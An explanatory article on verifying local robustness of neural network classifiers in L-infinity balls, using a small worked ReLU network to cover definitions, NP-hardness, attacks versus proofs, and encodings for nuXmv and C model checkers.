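# Local robustness of neural networks in an L-infinity ball, and what a model checker proves by varying inputs

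## What is local robustness, and what is an L-infinity ball?

A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same class to every input within a set distance of that input. Researchers usually measure this distance as the largest change to any single coordinate, which is called the L-infinity distance. The inputs within the set distance form a box called the L-infinity ball. For a greyscale image, the box contains every image made by changing each pixel's brightness by no more than a fixed amount.

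Local robustness matters because nobody can fully specify what an image classifier should do. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts classifiers with a program that computes factorials. We can prove that program correct against the mathematical definition of a factorial, but there is no such definition for recognising cats. We can still state conditions that a sensible classifier should meet, and the one researchers have studied most is that a small change to the input should not change the classifier's answer.

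Trained networks often fail to be locally robust. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once a single pixel is turned green. A slightly altered input that gets the wrong class is called an adversarial example. Attacks are programs that search for adversarial examples using heuristics, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that they can miss one that exists. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a proof has to cover every input in the box.

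### A network small enough to check by hand

A feedforward classifier takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn) and passes it through layers. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x), where f(x) is the list of scores.

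The running example has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. Its hidden neurons depend only on the sum u = x1 + x2:

t(u) = ReLU(u − 1.01) − 2·ReLU(u − 1.05) + ReLU(u − 1.09)

score of A = 1

score of B = k·t(u), with k = 50

The graph of t is shaped like a tent. All three neurons output zero up to u = 1.01. Between 1.01 and 1.05, only ReLU(u − 1.01) is active, and t rises with slope 1 to a height of 0.04. Past 1.05, the term −2·ReLU(u − 1.05) changes the slope to −1, and t returns to zero at u = 1.09. After that, the three terms cancel and t stays at zero.

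| u = x1 + x2 | t(u) | Score of A | Score of B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 1.03 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1.05 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 1.07 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1.09 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |

The network outputs class B on a thin diagonal strip of the plane, where x1 + x2 lies between 1.03 and 1.07, and class A everywhere else. We check robustness around the centre input (some papers say "seed input") x0 = (0.5, 0.5), where u = 1. The perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed in any one coordinate, is 0.1.

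### Three distances, one of which gives a box

The change in coordinate i is d_i = x_i − x0_i. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, |d1| + … + |dn|. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d1² + … + dn²). The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change, max_i |d_i|. From the centre (0.5, 0.5) to the point (0.525, 0.525), the L1 distance is 0.05, the L2 distance is about 0.035, and the L-infinity distance is 0.025.

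The L-infinity ball of radius ε is the set of all x with max_i |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε. A maximum is at most ε exactly when every term in it is at most ε, so this one condition splits into n separate ones:

x0_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + ε, for every i.

Each coordinate can vary within an interval of length 2ε independently of the others, so the L-infinity ball is a box. For the example network, it is the square from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions, including its edges and corners.

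In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a diamond, and in both a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for the other. In the L-infinity ball, all coordinates can change by the full ε at once, so the L1 and L2 distances from the centre to a corner grow with the number of coordinates. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and at ε = 0.1 a corner of its box lies at L1 distance 78.4 and L2 distance 2.8 from the centre.

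Convention is a major reason for choosing this ball. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the vast majority of work on local robustness uses it, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) adopts it because earlier verification research did. *FocusBranch* (2026) studies a different threat model, the L0 ball, which limits how many pixels may change but lets those pixels take any valid value. Changing one coordinate is enough to make the example network fail that test, since (0.55, 0.5) has u = 1.05 and gets class B.

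### The definition, the margin and the radius

A classifier f is locally robust at x0 with radius ε if

for all x with max_i |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε: argmax f(x) = argmax f(x0).

"For all" means every real-valued point in the box. A single point with a different class, called a counterexample, refutes the property.

An equivalent form uses the margin. Let c be the expected class. The margin at x is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class:

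m(x) = f_c(x) − max_{j≠c} f_j(x).

A positive margin means that class c wins, and a negative margin means a misclassification. The classifier is robust when the smallest margin in the ball is positive. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, robustness depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Kaulen and colleagues state the problem as finding this minimum and checking its sign. This form is useful because a proof needs only a positive lower bound on the minimum, not its exact value.

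In the example network, the margin is m(x) = 1 − 50·t(x1 + x2). At the centre it is 1 − 0 = 1. At (0.525, 0.525) it is 1 − 50 × 0.04 = −1. That point is 0.025 away from the centre, inside the ball of radius 0.1, so the network is not locally robust in that ball.

The network is robust on a smaller ball. Its robustness radius at a given centre is the supremum of the ε at which it is robust there. In a ball of radius ε around (0.5, 0.5), the sum u ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. Class B requires u > 1.03, and the ball contains such a point when 1 + 2ε > 1.03, or ε > 0.015. For any ε below 0.015, every point in the ball gets class A, so the robustness radius is 0.015.

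At radius 0.015, the corner (0.515, 0.515) produces a tie. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of B, it is robust at every radius below 0.015 but not at 0.015, so the definition uses a supremum because there is no largest robust radius. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the "maximal safe radius" as the largest safe ε, while *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) takes the infimum of the ε values at which a violation exists. Except when there are ties, the three definitions give the same number.

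The radius depends on the norm used to measure distance, so it means little unless the norm is stated. Reaching class B requires raising x1 + x2 by 0.03, which takes an L1 distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of about 0.021, or an L-infinity distance of 0.015.

No formula gives the radius for a real network, and Elsaleh and colleagues describe the usual search by bisection. Smaller balls lie inside larger ones, so a proof of robustness at one ε also holds for every smaller ε, and a counterexample also rules out robustness at every larger ε. Each test therefore raises the lower bound on the radius or reduces the upper bound. On the example network, starting from the interval between 0 and 0.1, tests at 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125, 0.01875 and 0.015625 narrow the radius to between 0.0125 and 0.015625. Each test can be slow on larger networks. Elsaleh and colleagues tried 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection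 of handwritten digits, on a small fully connected network, and even their improved verifier found the radius to within 0.001 for only 185 of them before the time limit.

### What a model checker does, and when to believe a verdict

A model checker is a program that searches all behaviours of a formal model of a system for a violation of a stated property. Engineers have long used model checkers on hardware, security protocols and distributed software. If the checker finds a violation, it returns it as a counterexample. If it searches every behaviour without finding one, the property holds for the model. To check a classifier, one writes the network as the model and declares each input nondeterministic, meaning that the checker must consider every value in the input's declared range. The ranges are the intervals of the box, and the property is that the class stays the same. Some checkers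 run the model on listed values one at a time (enumerated search). Others treat the inputs as unknowns in a formula and use a solver to determine whether any value violates the property (symbolic search).

A verification method is sound if its verdict "robust" is always true of the inputs it claims to cover. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. Many verifiers are sound but not complete, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a verifier three possible outputs: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

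Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, though useless. Whether a program is sound depends as much on what it claims as on how it works. For example, a program that tries a thousand random points in the box and finds no error is sound if it claims robustness for those points, but unsound if it claims robustness for the whole box.

Interval arithmetic is sound, but because it bounds each neuron separately, it can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. If the example is centred at (0.6, 0.6) with ε = 0.05, u runs from 1.1 to 1.3, and over that whole range t is zero and the margin is 1. The separate bounds put ReLU(u − 1.01) between 0.09 and 0.29, ReLU(u − 1.05) between 0.05 and 0.25, and ReLU(u − 1.09) between 0.01 and 0.21. Combining these as if the neurons could vary independently gives a t anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and a score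 for B of up to 20. The method therefore cannot exclude class B and returns "unknown". Complete verifiers usually solve this by splitting the problem into smaller pieces until the bounds on each piece are tight enough.

### Variants of the definition

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) puts existing definitions of robustness into a common scheme. A violation is an input that is admissible, is close enough to the original, and changes the model's behaviour in a specified way. Most variants of the definition change one of these conditions.

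Local robustness can be defined using either the true label or the predicted one. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) compares each prediction with the network's prediction at the centre, as in the formula above. Kwiatkowska and Zhang compare it with the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the centre correctly. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every neighbour of that 7, it satisfies the predicted-label definition but fails the true-label definition at every radius, including zero. A common solution is to check only correctly classified centres.

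The predicted-label version needs no true label, so it can be applied to inputs that arrive after deployment, but it establishes only consistency. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) observes, certifying correctness would require the model to have some notion of ground truth when it is used, and no current method comes close to supplying one.

Local robustness can also be defined with a bound on how much the scores may change, instead of "same class". This suits networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle. For the example network, suppose no score may change by more than 0.5. The score of A never changes, and the score of B reaches 0.5 at u = 1.02, so this version holds up to a radius of 0.01. It is stricter here than the class version, but a looser bound could make it more lenient.

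Admissibility mostly concerns clipping the ball to the range of valid inputs. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a black pixel with value 0 cannot get darker. At ε = 0.1, its interval should run from 0 to 0.1 instead of from −0.1 to 0.1. The clipped ball is still a box. Robustness on the full ball implies robustness on the clipped one, but the converse does not always hold, because a counterexample in the full ball may have negative pixel values, which no camera produces. Clipping does not change the example square from 0.4 to 0.6, which lies well inside the valid range.

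Global robustness extends the requirement to the ball around every input. No useful classifier can satisfy its plainest form, because wherever two classes meet, some inputs are arbitrarily close to inputs of a different class. Researchers therefore restrict it to confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The asymmetric version requires all neighbours of a confidently classified input to share its class. The weaker symmetric version counts a disagreement only if both inputs are classified confidently. Verifiers for global robustness do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle, so people estimate global robustness by checking a set of local balls, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* notes.

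### Objections to the ball

The definition assumes that every input in the ball should get the same class as the centre, which is false at large radii. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the uniform grey image lies in the ball of every image, so no classifier can be robust at two images of different classes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the correct label can change within an L-infinity ball at even smaller values of ε. They altered MNIST digits to change what people would call them while staying inside the ball, some with an automatic procedure and others by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the automatic procedure succeeded on 21 per cent of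 the digits and hand editing on 26 per cent. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 per cent.

They also tested a network that had been proven to keep the correct label on 87 per cent of the MNIST test images under any change within ε = 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, and the network did keep its answer across the ball, but that made it wrong on these digits because the edits had changed the correct label.

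The natural response is to choose a smaller ε, as verification benchmarks do with MNIST radii such as 0.03 and 0.05. Perturbations of this size seem to me too small to matter for most digits, though choosing a smaller ε does not eliminate the problem entirely.

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to be robust at a smaller radius, below ε = 0.1, did worse than an undefended network on the digits they had altered. They also prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Both results are arguments against training for robustness in a ball as a goal in its own right, but one can still check a finished network on a ball small enough that the label is not in doubt.

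In 2025, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the label is in doubt at benchmark radii in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, using αβ-CROWN, a leading neural network verifier. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if the network's new label was defensible for the altered image. Since people could not inspect thousands of images, they used nine other classifiers instead and counted a label as defensible if at least three of them gave it. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the verifier found 695 counterexamples, of which 48 (6.9 per cent) were false positives by this test.

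The researchers then checked these images by hand. They judged 13 of the 48 to be real errors after all, and among the other 647 they found 44 where the network's answer was defensible. That makes 79 false positives among the 695 MNIST counterexamples, or 11.4 per cent (the paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not follow from its own counts). For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same check gives 35 out of 615, or 5.7 per cent. These rates are rough because the check covers only one network and one radius per collection.

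To fix this, they let the network give any label that the group of classifiers gives to the centre image. With this rule, the false positives on the MNIST network fell to 22 out of 682, or 3.2 per cent. But the rule fixes the permitted labels at the centre and applies them across the ball, so if the centre image could be read as a 1 or a 7, the network may label a clear 1 in the same ball as a 7 without this counting as an error.

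Another complaint is that the definition counts a hesitant error in full. In *Verifying rich robustness properties*, Afzal and colleagues give the case of a horse that a network recognises with 86 per cent confidence. After a perturbation of 16/255 the answer becomes "deer", with 24 per cent confidence against 20 for "horse". Confidence here is the softmax of the scores, 100·e^(y_c) / Σ e^(y_i), which turns them into percentages that sum to 100. They propose several graded definitions:

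- Relaxed robustness ignores a misclassification whose confidence is below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness applies when the network is confident at the centre, and requires both the same class and a confidence that stays above a second threshold throughout the ball.
- Smoothness limits how far the confidence in the centre's class may move in either direction.
- Top-k robustness, which they take over from earlier work, requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same.

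All of these change only the condition on the output, and the paper encodes them as a few extra network layers so that existing verifiers can check them. The confidence-based ones approximate softmax. Proofs remain valid despite the approximation, but a reported counterexample can have a confidence below the threshold. With ten classes and τ = 80, the paper's bound guarantees a confidence of only about 31 per cent.

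In the example network, class B's best score is 2 against 1 for A, a confidence of 73 per cent, and class A's confidence never exceeds 73 per cent either. With τ = 80, the network therefore passes the relaxed test at ε = 0.1 and at any other radius, but only because its confidence never reaches the threshold. Another, practical reason to use the strict definition is that if the rest of a system acts on the class alone, a low-confidence error does as much damage as a high-confidence one.

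A change in brightness or contrast can move a picture outside a small L-infinity ball even though a person would see the same scene. For example, brightening every pixel by 0.2 puts the picture outside a ball of radius 0.1. Widening the radius to 0.2 includes the brighter picture, but it also includes every pattern of noise that changes each pixel by up to 0.2, and the network may well fail on some of that noise.

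In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) vary the brightness or contrast of the whole image instead of varying each pixel separately. For brightness, they add an input b, with |b| ≤ β, and set each pixel to x0_i + b. For contrast, they use a factor c close to 1 and set each pixel to μ + c·(x0_i − μ), where μ is a fixed mean brightness. The verifier then searches an interval for b or c, with the original image held fixed. They found that a prototype Airbus classifier was much more sensitive to L-infinity noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. For brightness, the direction of this result is expected because the L-infinity ball of radius β already includes every uniform shift of at most β, so a network must be at least as robust to those shifts alone as to the whole ball.

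In the example network, it does no better. A uniform shift of b moves the input along the diagonal to (0.5 + b, 0.5 + b). This is the shortest path to the strip where the network outputs class B, and the output changes once b exceeds 0.015.

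## Why does the definition require checking every input in the ball?

Local robustness is a claim about every input in the ball, so one counterexample refutes it, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it once. Passing a finite number of tests does not prove robustness, because the ball contains infinitely many points and the tests leave out almost all of them.

Whether many passed tests make an error implausible depends on the network. Suppose a tester picks a thousand points in the example square. Their sums u = x1 + x2 take at most a thousand different values. For any two neighbouring values a and b, we can build a network whose tent rises from zero at a, peaks halfway and returns to zero at b. The peak has height (b − a)/2, so the score of B exceeds 1 there for any k above 2/(b − a). This network outputs class A at all thousand test points, with the full margin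 of 1, but outputs class B on a strip where u lies between a and b. The same construction works for a million points. A proof of robustness therefore needs information about the network beyond the test results, such as its weights.

### When one corner is enough

With the weights in hand, checking every input does not have to mean running the network on every input. If the margin is linear, one input is enough. A linear margin has the form

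m(x) = m(x0) + w1·d1 + … + wn·dn,

where d_i is the change in coordinate i and w_i is the amount by which the margin changes per unit of that coordinate. Coordinates in the L-infinity ball vary independently, so we can minimise each term separately. The smallest value of w_i·d_i is −ε·|w_i|. We reach it by lowering the coordinate by ε if w_i is positive and raising it by ε if w_i is negative. Adding up the terms gives

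smallest margin = m(x0) − ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|).

A linear margin is smallest at a corner of the box, and we can find that corner from the signs of the weights. For example, suppose the margin equals 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and has weights 3 and −2. At ε = 0.1, the margin is smallest at (0.4, 0.6), where it is 1 − 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Since this is positive, this one calculation proves robustness for the whole square. The smallest margin reaches zero at ε = 1/5 = 0.2, which is the robustness radius. With ten classes, we repeat the calculation for each of the nine rivals.

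The formula also shows how invisible changes can add up. Suppose a linear classifier for 784-pixel images has weights of size 0.02. At ε = 0.1, changing one pixel can shift the margin by only 0.002, but changing all of them can lower it by 1.568.

Some attacks apply the same idea to networks that are not linear. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks listed in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), calculates the gradient at the centre, treats it as w, and moves to the corresponding corner. That corner is the worst point when the margin is linear, but a neural network may have a worse point elsewhere in the ball.

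### Why the corners can miss an error

In the example network, the corners of the square have u = 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The tent is zero at all these values and at the centre, so all five points have a margin of 1. The network still outputs class B on 15 per cent of the square.

We can check this figure by comparing areas. For s between 1 and 1.2, the part of the square above the line x1 + x2 = s is a right triangle with two sides of length 1.2 − s, so its area is (1.2 − s)²/2. This area is 0.01445 for s = 1.03 and 0.00845 for s = 1.07, so the strip between the two lines has area 0.006. The whole square has area 0.04.

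The corners lie outside the strip because one neuron has a negative weight. Without the term −2·ReLU(u − 1.05), the score of B would keep rising with u, and checking the corner (0.6, 0.6) would reveal the error. The negative term brings the score back down before u reaches its value at that corner.

The gradient at the centre is not enough to establish robustness either. All three neurons output zero around u = 1, so small changes to the input do not affect the margin. If we assumed the whole ball behaved this way, we would set every w_i to zero and conclude that the network is robust at any radius.

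### Checking the pieces

Each ReLU is either off (negative input) or on (positive input). Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin over the part of the box where those states hold is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

Three neurons have eight combinations of states, but only four occur here because the neurons switch on in a fixed order as u grows.

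| Range of u in the square | Neurons on | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.01 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 to 1.05 | first | 1 − 50·(u − 1.01) | −1 |
| 1.05 to 1.09 | first and second | 1 − 50·(1.09 − u) | −1 |
| 1.09 to 1.2 | all three | 1 | 1 |

These four calculations cover every point of the square and show that the smallest margin is −1. If k were 20 instead of 50, the smallest margin would be 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the same four calculations would prove the network robust.

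Each extra neuron can double the number of combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver that handles each case separately may face 2^n subproblems for a network with n ReLUs. The networks they wanted to verify had 300 ReLUs each, which could mean 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, subproblems.

### Why no fast exact method is likely

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

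The proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The hard part is ruling out input values between 0 and 1.

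Katz and colleagues tried to do this with the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small constant. They required it to lie between 0 and ε, which was meant to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this excludes nothing: at x = 0.5, for example, the expression is zero, which satisfies the requirement. They repaired the proof and showed that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables, their network calculates

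y = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − s_j),

where the second sum runs over the clauses and s_j adds up the three entries of clause j. An entry X_i contributes x_i, and an entry "not X_i" contributes 1 − x_i. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value. Every input ranges from 0 to 1.

The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only when every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, each clause with no true entry subtracts 1, and the others subtract nothing. So y can reach n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

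To turn this into a question about local robustness, let y be the score of class B and give class A the constant score n/2 − ½. The inputs fill an L-infinity ball of radius ½ around the centre (½, …, ½). At the centre y is zero, so the network outputs class A. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the matching corner has y = n/2 and gets class B. If no assignment does, y never exceeds n/2 − 1, provided each clause uses three different variables. Moving inputs away from a corner can reduce the penalty for a false clause, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much. Every point in the ball then gets class A, so the network is robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

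For instance, with the single clause "X1 or X2 or X3", class A scores 1. At the corner (1, 0, 0) the clause is true, so class B scores 1.5. At (0, 0, 0) the clause is false, so B scores only 0.5.

A fast program that always decided local robustness correctly would therefore also solve 3-SAT, as would a fast attack that never missed a counterexample. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) places several robustness problems under the L-infinity distance in co-NP, the class in which a "no" answer, here meaning that the network is not robust, has a short certificate. For a ReLU network, a list of which neurons are on and off can serve as the certificate. If NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers expect, some robust networks have no comparably short proof of robustness.

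### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, such as networks built to encode logic puzzles, and networks trained for practical tasks may be easier to check. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the states of about 10 per cent of the neurons produced bounds that determined the states of all the others.

A small ball also makes the check easier. In the example network, u never exceeds 1.01 at any radius up to 0.005, so no neuron switches on and a single linear calculation covers the ball. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that in networks trained for robustness, a significant fraction of the ReLUs provably never changed state within the ball, though the fraction fell as the radius grew.

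Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. It remains NP-hard for networks with only one hidden layer, and for networks in which every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

### An early exhaustive check

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small networks. Each took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and chose among five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not think this was enough to rule out errors between the simulated cases.

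Local robustness was checked on one of the networks, in L-infinity balls of five radii around each of five arbitrary inputs. Of the 25 checks, 19 returned "robust" and 6 returned a counterexample. Points 2, 3 and 5 were robust at every radius. Points 1 and 4 were robust at 0.01 and 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05 and the two larger radii.

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
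| 0.01 | robust, 57 s | robust, 1 s | robust, 6 s |
| 0.025 | robust, 609 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | robust, 863 s | robust, 14,560 s |

At point 1, finding a counterexample at radius 0.05 took 24 seconds, while proving that none exists at radius 0.025 took ten minutes. At point 5, checking the largest ball, with radius 0.1, took about four hours. A proof for that ball also covers the smaller ones, so the other four checks mainly show how running time grows with the radius.

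We cannot determine how often the network is robust from five arbitrary points. The proof method is sound in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and acknowledged that monitoring it did not guarantee soundness.

### Failed attacks as evidence

For larger networks, an exact check is usually infeasible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a large gap between the networks that researchers can fully verify and those in practical use, and auditors rely mainly on attacks. They usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when attacked. This is only an upper limit on the share that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball, because the attack may have missed counterexamples that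 a stronger attack would find.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, excluding two others that came with proofs. The papers proposing the nine defences claimed that they worked even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

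Most strong attacks at the time used gradients. Such an attack calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, takes a small step that increases the error, and repeats, moving back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. If the gradient is zero, random or wrong, the attack can fail even when the ball contains many counterexamples.

One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a small change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding also removes the useful gradient that an attack needs. Combined with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, the defence reportedly achieved 80 per cent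 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but calculated gradients as if it were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. At the same radius, the accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images fell from 32.8 per cent to zero. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, fell from 46 to 9 per cent.

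Both defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not undermine the claims made for them. Their figures of 47 and 15 per cent are still upper limits.

The example network has the same weakness, though nobody designed it in. A gradient attack that starts at (0.5, 0.5) never moves because the gradient there is zero, even if we widen the radius to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues list this failure as a warning sign, since an attack with a large enough radius should always succeed. Another warning sign is that random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none. That would happen here, because 15 per cent of the square is in class B.

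*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) says that attacks tailored to a defence still often defeat it. Measuring how much an attack overstates robustness requires the exact answer for the same images. Complete verifiers can compute that answer for small networks, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* notes that their running time grows exponentially. The overstatement is therefore hardest to measure for larger networks, whose robustness estimates depend most on attacks.

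A network can also pass its tests on one machine and fail on another. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks deliberately altered to behave differently depending on the computer's numerical precision. One classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Because the alteration was deliberate, this result doesn't show how common such failures are, but no number of tests in 64-bit arithmetic would have revealed the problem.

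## How are a network and its perturbed inputs written for a model checker?

Before a model checker can search the ball, someone has to write the network, the ball and the robustness property in the checker's input language. For a trained classifier, this takes four steps:

1. Write the weights and biases as constants, since training is over and they no longer change.
2. Declare one nondeterministic variable per coordinate. It can stand for the perturbation d_i, with bounds −ε and ε, or for the input x_i itself, with bounds x0_i − ε and x0_i + ε.
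3. Compute the layers in order. The weighted sums need only multiplication and addition, and each ReLU is a single if-then-else.
4. State that the output class always equals the expected one.

If the translation contains an error, such as a wrong sign on one weight, the model checker's proof applies to a different network. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) therefore first runs the translated model on test inputs with known outputs.

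Naseer and colleagues set the bounds in step 2 as a percentage of each input's value. Around the centre (0.5, 0.5), noise of 20 per cent gives ε = 0.1 on both coordinates, which is the example square. If the centre's coordinates differ, so do the sides of the box, and a coordinate of zero cannot change. The box therefore has no single radius ε in general, although they call it an L-infinity ball.

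### The example as a state-transition model

A state-transition model consists of variables, their possible starting values, and rules for how they change at each step. nuXmv is a model checker for such models. Its predecessor NuSMV handled only variables with finitely many values, and Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, in *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, describe how they added real numbers and unbounded integers. In its language, the example network looks like this:

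```
MODULE main
FROZENVAR
  d1 : real;
  d2 : real;
VAR
  class : {none, class_a, class_b};
DEFINE
  u  := (0.5 + d1) + (0.5 + d2);
  h1 := case u > 1.01 : u - 1.01; TRUE : 0.0; esac;
  h2 := case u > 1.05 : u - 1.05; TRUE : 0.0; esac;
  h3 := case u > 1.09 : u - 1.09; TRUE : 0.0; esac;
  score_a := 1.0;
  score_b := 50.0 * h1 - 100.0 * h2 + 50.0 * h3;
INIT
  d1 >= -0.1 & d1 <= 0.1 & d2 >= -0.1 & d2 <= 0.1;
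ASSIGN
  init(class) := none;
  next(class) := case score_a > score_b : class_a;
                      TRUE : class_b; esac;
LTLSPEC G (class = none | class = class_a);
```

The perturbations d1 and d2 are frozen variables, so they take some value at the start and keep it. The language cannot declare a real variable with a range, so the bounds of the box go into the INIT constraint. The variable `class` starts as `none` and after one step is set to the class the network predicts, with ties going to class B.

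The last line is a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G ("globally") means in every state of a run, X means in the next state, and F ("eventually") means in the current state or some later one. This formula requires that in every state of every run, the network either has not answered yet or has answered A.

Naseer and colleagues put the noise bounds in the property instead of the model. Their formula has the form "G correct or F out-of-bounds", which means that either the output is always correct or the noise leaves the permitted range at some point. A run with excessive noise satisfies the formula whatever the network outputs, so only runs whose noise stays in that range can violate it.

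According to the *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues, 2019), the tool's batch mode works only for finite-state models. This model has real variables, so it has to be checked from the interactive prompt, where the command `msat_check_ltlspec_bmc` runs a bounded check of the temporal property.

### The example as a C program

Software model checkers read ordinary program code, so here the translation is mostly a matter of writing out the network in C and replacing the input with an unknown one:

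```
#include <assert.h>
extern float __VERIFIER_nondet_float(void);
extern void  __VERIFIER_assume(int);

float relu(float z) { return z > 0.0f ? z : 0.0f; }

int main(void) {
  float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= 0.4f && x1 <= 0.6f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= 0.4f && x2 <= 0.6f);

  float u = x1 + x2;
  float t = relu(u - 1.01f) - 2.0f * relu(u - 1.05f)
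          + relu(u - 1.09f);
  float margin = 1.0f - 50.0f * t;
  assert(margin > 0.0f);
  return 0;
}
```

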